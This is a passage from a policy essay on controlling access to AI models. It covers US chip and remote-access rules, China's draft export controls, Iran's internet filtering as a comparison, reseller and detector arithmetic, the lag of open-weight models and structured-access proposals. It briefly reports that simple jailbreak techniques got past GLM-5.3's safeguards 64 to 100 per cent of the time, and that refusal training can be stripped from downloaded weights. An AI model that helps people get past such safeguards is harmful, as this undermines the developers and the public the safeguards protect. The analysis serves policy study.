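The Megaspeed case supports the rule if the suspicions about remote access are right, because controls on shipping chips to China then left a large gap, and closing it was sensible. The suspicions about smuggling do not support the rule, because smuggling was already illegal and a further prohibition does not help investigators find the chips.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the controls it has announced, along with the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. To check one Malaysian data centre thoroughly, an investigator might have to trace a customer's owners through several countries, measure how much computing power the customer used, establish whether two sites were linked and find out what the chips were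 being used for. BIS leaves most of this work to exporters and operators, who lose business whenever they refuse a customer.

There are also doubts about how the government prepared the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury and the National Security Council may have wanted to end a delay at BIS, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had called the rule long-awaited. But BIS has the most experience of interpreting such rules, processing licences and investigating violations, and it has to do all three for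 a rule it did not write.

### What China proposes to control

China's commerce ministry published its own draft controls on 16 October 2026. They list 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' access to it through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

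Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has a restricted model it has not published. A company in São Paulo could use the model through an API without a Chinese export licence, as long as the servers were in China. The laboratory would need a licence to install the same model on servers in Brazil. The American letter of June, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using a model that had never left Anthropic's control.

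The Chinese approach helps the exporting state keep control of a model. A model on a server in Beijing remains under Chinese law, so the authorities can order the company to cut off a foreign customer or hand over records. Once the weights are on a server in Brazil, a dishonest customer could copy them. The exemption also lets Chinese companies keep selling AI services abroad, which Beijing has good reason to encourage.

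Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, so the controls would not affect weights that people can already download, such as Kimi K3's. Other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process, so a future open-weight release might need permission, depending on how the final rules define an export.

The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. The draft already affects exporters, since companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

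A country that built its national gateway around a Chinese model would therefore depend on foreign companies or governments whether it used the model remotely or ran it itself. If the gateway forwarded requests to servers in China, it would need no Chinese export licence, but the provider could read the requests and end the service at any time. If the operator ran an unpublished model on its own servers, citizens' requests would stay in the country, but the operator might need China's permission to obtain the model and US permission to import the chips.

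## What the cases share and where the Iranian comparison fails

The Iranian, Chinese and American controls differ in purpose and technology, but they have some of the same weaknesses.

| Case | Who controls it | Where it stands | What it checks | How it leaks | Who bears the cost | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ordinary filters | State councils, through TIC | Mostly the border | Site names and protocols | VPNs | Most users, in money and speed | No known procedure |
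| Iran's allowlist | Supreme National Security Council, through TIC | The border | Addresses | Shared connections, Starlink | Everyone not on the list | No known procedure |
| White SIM cards and Internet Pro | Security bodies; operators sell access | Mobile operators | National ID, occupation, business papers | Resold lines, leaked codes | Customers, and people who don't qualify | Operators disclaim responsibility |
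| China's approval of AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China | The provider, backed by border filters | The model's answers | VPNs, resellers | Providers, and people who want foreign models | Providers deal with the regulator; users don't |
| Company country lists | The developer | The developer's servers | Location, payment, ownership, sometimes ID | Transfer stations, borrowed identities | People in unlisted countries, and honest customers under suspicion | Only the company |
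| US order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Anthropic's servers | Nationality | Other models could do the same tasks | Every customer of both models | One customer sued; no ruling |
| Vetted access to Mythos | Anthropic, for a time with the government | Anthropic's servers | The organisation and its purpose | Potentially, a member's staff or systems | Defenders left off the list | No known outside body |
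| US data centre rule | Bureau of Industry and Security | Data centres abroad | Ultimate parent, amount of computing | Hidden owners, split rentals | Operators and their customers | Operators can apply for a licence |

Many of these leaks depend on someone who already has approved access. When Iran's allowlist stopped most VPNs, people selling access switched to approved lines. Anthropic's country list likewise created a market in accounts that appear to belong to people in supported countries. Stricter gating can therefore shift the problem from outsiders to insiders, who are harder to catch because most of what they do is legitimate.

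Those who restrict access also lose by it. Anthropic gave up revenue from Chinese-owned companies, and Iran's government damaged its own economy. But much of the harm falls on people the restrictions were never meant to stop, and they have little chance to object.

### A hypothetical gateway

Suppose an American developer agrees to serve a country of 50 million people only through one operator licensed by that country's government. Anyone with a national ID can apply for an account. The developer refuses all other requests from the country's IP addresses.

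Residents could bypass the operator through resellers like China's transfer stations, whose requests seem to come from another country. The government could try to block the VPNs and relays that make this possible, but Iran stopped most VPNs only by putting the whole internet behind an allowlist. Supervising chatbot use could hardly justify imposing that on an economy.

Some requests would bypass the operator unintentionally. An accountant might use software from an Irish company that sends her figures to the same model from servers in Dublin. The model's developer would see only an Irish business customer. Iran's officials had trouble listing the foreign services that domestic apps relied on. To prevent this kind of bypass, the government would have to find every foreign product that uses a model and persuade each maker to route one country's requests through the operator.

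The number of people who deliberately evaded the gateway would depend largely on its terms. Internet Pro charged about five times the ordinary price and required business papers, which left many people with no legal way to connect. An operator that charged the developer's normal price and admitted every adult would give people much less reason to go to a reseller. It would still lose people who didn't want a state-licensed company handling their questions.

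### Checking who the customers are

The operator could establish its customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. It could tie each account to a national ID number, as SHAHKAR does with phone lines, though it still would not know who was using the account.

Proposals for identity checks in AI mostly concern computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud companies verify large customers, ask what they plan to build and keep logs linked to their identity, so that access can be traced and revoked. Such checks suit customers doing long, expensive training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that identity checks on the use of finished models must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs. An operator can't ask for a project description before each request, so it has to check people when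 they join and then look for suspicious behaviour.

In a hypothetical case, an operator has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000, or 0.1 per cent, belong to people the rules prohibit. A detector flags 95 per cent of the prohibited accounts and 1 per cent of the others. That produces 9,500 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, so fewer than 9 per cent of the flags are correct. If the operator closed every flagged account, it would cut off more than ten permitted customers for each prohibited one.

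To make half the flags correct, the operator would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Alternatively, it could put the flagged accounts through a second check. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, 9,025 prohibited accounts and 999 honest ones would remain flagged, and 90 per cent of the flags would be correct. But 109,400 people would have to go through the second check, and the errors probably wouldn't be independent. Both checks might flag a student abroad who shares a flat and a connection with five others.

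### Reading the requests

The developer already screens content for misuse, so having the operator read the questions too would help only if the operator knew something the developer didn't. For instance, it might know that a customer asking about a power station's control system works at the station. The operator could attach that fact to the request without keeping a copy of the question.

The operator would also need to give each customer a code number that the developer could see. Otherwise the developer would see all the operator's customers as one, and could no longer spot groups of accounts acting together, which is how Anthropic spotted the distillation campaigns.

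The developer would have to trust what the operator told it. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself and wants to cheat. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. A licensed operator answers to its own government, so the developer would struggle to find out if that government had its intelligence service use the model under a hospital's code number.

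### A million seats and a hundred resellers

Now suppose the operator also offers a stronger model to one million approved professionals, and one in 10,000 of them resells access to 50 people. Although 99.99 per cent of the approved customers are honest, the 100 resellers give access to 5,000 people the operator never checked.

Iran relied on signed pledges and occasional crackdowns to prevent resale. The operator could also limit each seat's usage. If each seat were limited to 100 requests a day, the resellers together could pass on at most 10,000 a day, or two per outsider. The limit wouldn't reduce the number of outsiders, but it would make the service much less useful to them and less profitable for the resellers.

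It would also make copying the model very slow. At 10,000 requests a day, collecting the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would take more than four years. But a programmer's AI agent can easily need more than 100 requests a day. If the operator raised the limit to 10,000 per seat, the same 100 resellers could supply 16 million exchanges in 16 days. Limits therefore work best when the operator bases them on each customer's normal work and investigates anyone who asks for more.

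How much leakage is tolerable depends on the harm. If the aim is to prevent distillation, the operator can ignore thousands of outsiders who ask two questions a day. If the model would give a usable method for making a biological weapon, one question from one outsider could be too many. Neither a volume limit nor a detector that needs weeks of activity to find a pattern would help in that case.

For dangers of the second kind, the restriction should apply to the answer. If the model refuses the request from everyone except a small group whose work requires it, a resold ordinary seat gives no access to the dangerous material. The classifier that Anthropic added in June worked on answers in this way. Classifiers also make mistakes, but a national list of a million approved people is a much weaker defence against a single dangerous answer.

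### Cutting off a seat or a country

A developer can close an account within seconds, and the operator could close a seat just as fast. Both would need a way to correct mistakes. Iran's suspensions of critics' SIM cards show how damaging this power can be when the people who use it don't have to explain their decisions.

The gateway would also make it easier to cut off the whole country, because the American government would need to send only one instruction, naming one customer. Such an order would be simpler to enforce and would spare users elsewhere, but it would leave the importing country very exposed. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), an opinion article, argues that allies need to know in advance what level of capability they will get, when the United States may restrict it and what protects them from abrupt withdrawal. In return, they would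 accept common security standards, report incidents and limit onward transfer. A government that licensed a single operator without such terms would be taking a large risk.

Broad orders also tend to provoke more opposition. The June order affected American customers as well as foreign ones, and one of them sued. If a gateway or a database had let Anthropic exclude only foreigners, fewer Americans would have had a reason to object, and the order might have lasted longer. Madory and ASL19 make a similar argument about the exemptions for Iranian businesses. Other pressures helped end both restrictions, so neither case proves that more precise controls are easier to keep in place, but they may well be.

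### Where the comparison fails

An AI developer can read each request, so it can refuse one question and answer the next, whereas Iran's filters usually have to block a whole site to stop one page. A developer can also close a single account without affecting anyone else, while Iran could do something similar only to people it had already tied to a particular line. AI controls could therefore be much more precise than Iran's, although a skilled attacker can still disguise a request or divide it among several accounts.

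The developer of a hosted model also counts every token, and each answer uses some of the developer's computing power. The developer can therefore see how much a reseller's customers use, even if the reseller hides who they are. TIC can measure the traffic on a connection, but it can infer little from the volume about what people are doing, because a gigabyte may be a film or a thousand messages to relatives.

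The most important difference is purpose. Iran's government restricts the internet to censor its population, while AI companies and the US government mostly say they restrict models to prevent particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or the copying of a model. In January, Iran cut off almost everyone while its forces were killing protesters, and the shutdown helped hide what they did. The people affected also have different alternatives. Someone who can't use the newest Claude can usually use another model that is nearly as good, but an Iranian whose connection failed during the bombing often had no other way to find out whether a relative was alive.

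Some AI restrictions, including the June order and Anthropic's ownership rule, are much broader than the danger they are meant to address. American rules also protect a commercial and military lead over China, which is a different aim from preventing misuse. The difference in purpose is real, but each restriction needs evidence that it serves its stated purpose.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a system built for one purpose can serve another. Iran is good evidence for this, since a network meant to protect the country from foreign attack made the government's own shutdowns bearable, and its identity databases helped the authorities punish critics.

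A national AI operator would hold more revealing data than either, because people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. Software that searches those questions for plans to attack a power station could also search them for plans to hold a protest, and a future government would only need to change the instructions. Laws and independent audits could make that harder, but the operator would depend on its government for its licence.

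The objection is weaker against controls that developers run themselves. Developers can also read users' questions, and a government can pressure them, as the June order showed. But customers are spread among several companies and can switch between them, so no company has a record of a whole country's use. Anyone mainly worried about misuse of the controls should therefore prefer imperfect checks by several providers to a better check by one national operator.

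### How far open-weight models trail

A gate on closed models also differs from Iran's border in that people can download open-weight models as a substitute. How much the gate achieves therefore depends on how good the best open-weight models are.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. *Open-weight models* collects measurements that the research group Epoch AI made with its own index. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which promotes open software, estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones from the length of task a model can complete.

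Other tests focus on hacking. They include *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from its American counterpart, CAISI. Barry tested the newer GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
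|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
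| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These results put the lag at roughly three to seven months, but it changes with every release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had come out. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up by the summer of 2026. Barry's later figure suggests that they have since stopped catching up, though the two groups used different tests.

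The true gap may be larger. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated study of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

A lag in months can also hide a large gap in one dangerous ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability at its release, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent on a test of building working exploits, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026)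 reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a different test, of finding known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5. A developer that concentrates on one ability can evidently close the gap there much faster than general scores suggest.

### What a few months are worth

A gate on closed models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but can't prevent it for long. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reaches the same conclusion about export controls in general, noting that Cold War controls delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology without preventing it. The value of a delay depends on what people do in that time.

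The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that restricted release works. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

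Finding a flaw early protects people only if they install the fix in time. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A five-month head start is therefore useful for software that updates itself every few weeks, but much less useful for a hospital's scanner or a water company's pumps, which may go years without an update. If nobody can prepare a defence against a danger within a few months, restricting access only delays that danger.

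Once an open model matches a closed one, gating the closed one does much less good. Honest customers still have to go through the checks, while a capable attacker can download a model that nobody monitors. AISI points out that the developer of an open model permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. To keep its gateway effective, a government would also have to control the computing power needed to run such models. That would slow people down, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

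A downloaded model can also help a country avoid depending on any foreign gate. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. A country with such a model could license a national operator without needing anything from an American developer.

Access that gets around the restrictions may help open models catch up, since American sources say several Chinese laboratories that release weights have trained on Claude's answers. How much this helped them is unclear. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memo that said models trained this way do not match the originals' full performance, and argues that this is no longer consistently true. If he is right, volume limits and checks on resellers could extend closed models' lead.

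Open-weight developers have begun to add some controls of their own. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Removing data may protect people for longer than training a model to refuse, because users who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, according to AISI. But one developer's controls protect people only until another developer releases a model without them.

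### Proposals for structured access

Researchers have proposed ways to control access without relying on national borders. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) sets out the basic idea, which is that developers keep the model and let people use it under restrictions that users can't get round by modifying or copying it. The main closed models now work broadly this way. Later proposals concern who should get more access than the public, and to what.

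*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests giving cyber defenders better access than attackers. The developer would verify users, control which abilities each could use and monitor what they did. The paper also calls for research on a method that would recognise requests that could serve either attack or defence and answer them only for authorised people. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is a rough version of this. Under the proposal, someone in an unlisted country could use most of a model's abilities while the developer withheld the dangerous ones, a considerable improvement on a country list.

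*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as models become more capable. People could use deliberately limited models anonymously for learning. To use stronger ones, they would have to register and identify themselves, and the developer would record their use. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, with full logging. This is better than a gateway that ties every question to a national ID, because students and casual users could remain anonymous. But the top tier is too restrictive. More than a billion people already use AI, many of them through models at or near the frontier, and open-weight models that match today's frontier models would probably be available within months.

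Another proposal would help settle disputes like the one in June over how serious a bypass was. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* recommends a research API that gives outside researchers the minimum access their work requires. Interviews for the paper showed that the access researchers needed varied greatly by field. With such an API, an independent team could have tested the safeguards in June without being a customer, an investor or a government agency.

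Someone has to choose who qualifies for each of these schemes, and that choice can exclude the people the scheme should help. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report Z.ai's argument that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, instead of to a few organisations that a closed laboratory has picked. Z.ai sells a competing product, and its approach gave attackers the same tools two weeks after its partners got them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

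Z.ai's criticism is still a good one. Volunteers maintain much of the free software that banks and hospitals run, and many of them have no employer, office or company number to put on a form. A vetting scheme designed for organisations would turn them away for the same reason Internet Pro turned away Iran's freelancers. AI developers could instead vet them by their public record of work on that software, which is easy to check and harder to fake than a business address.
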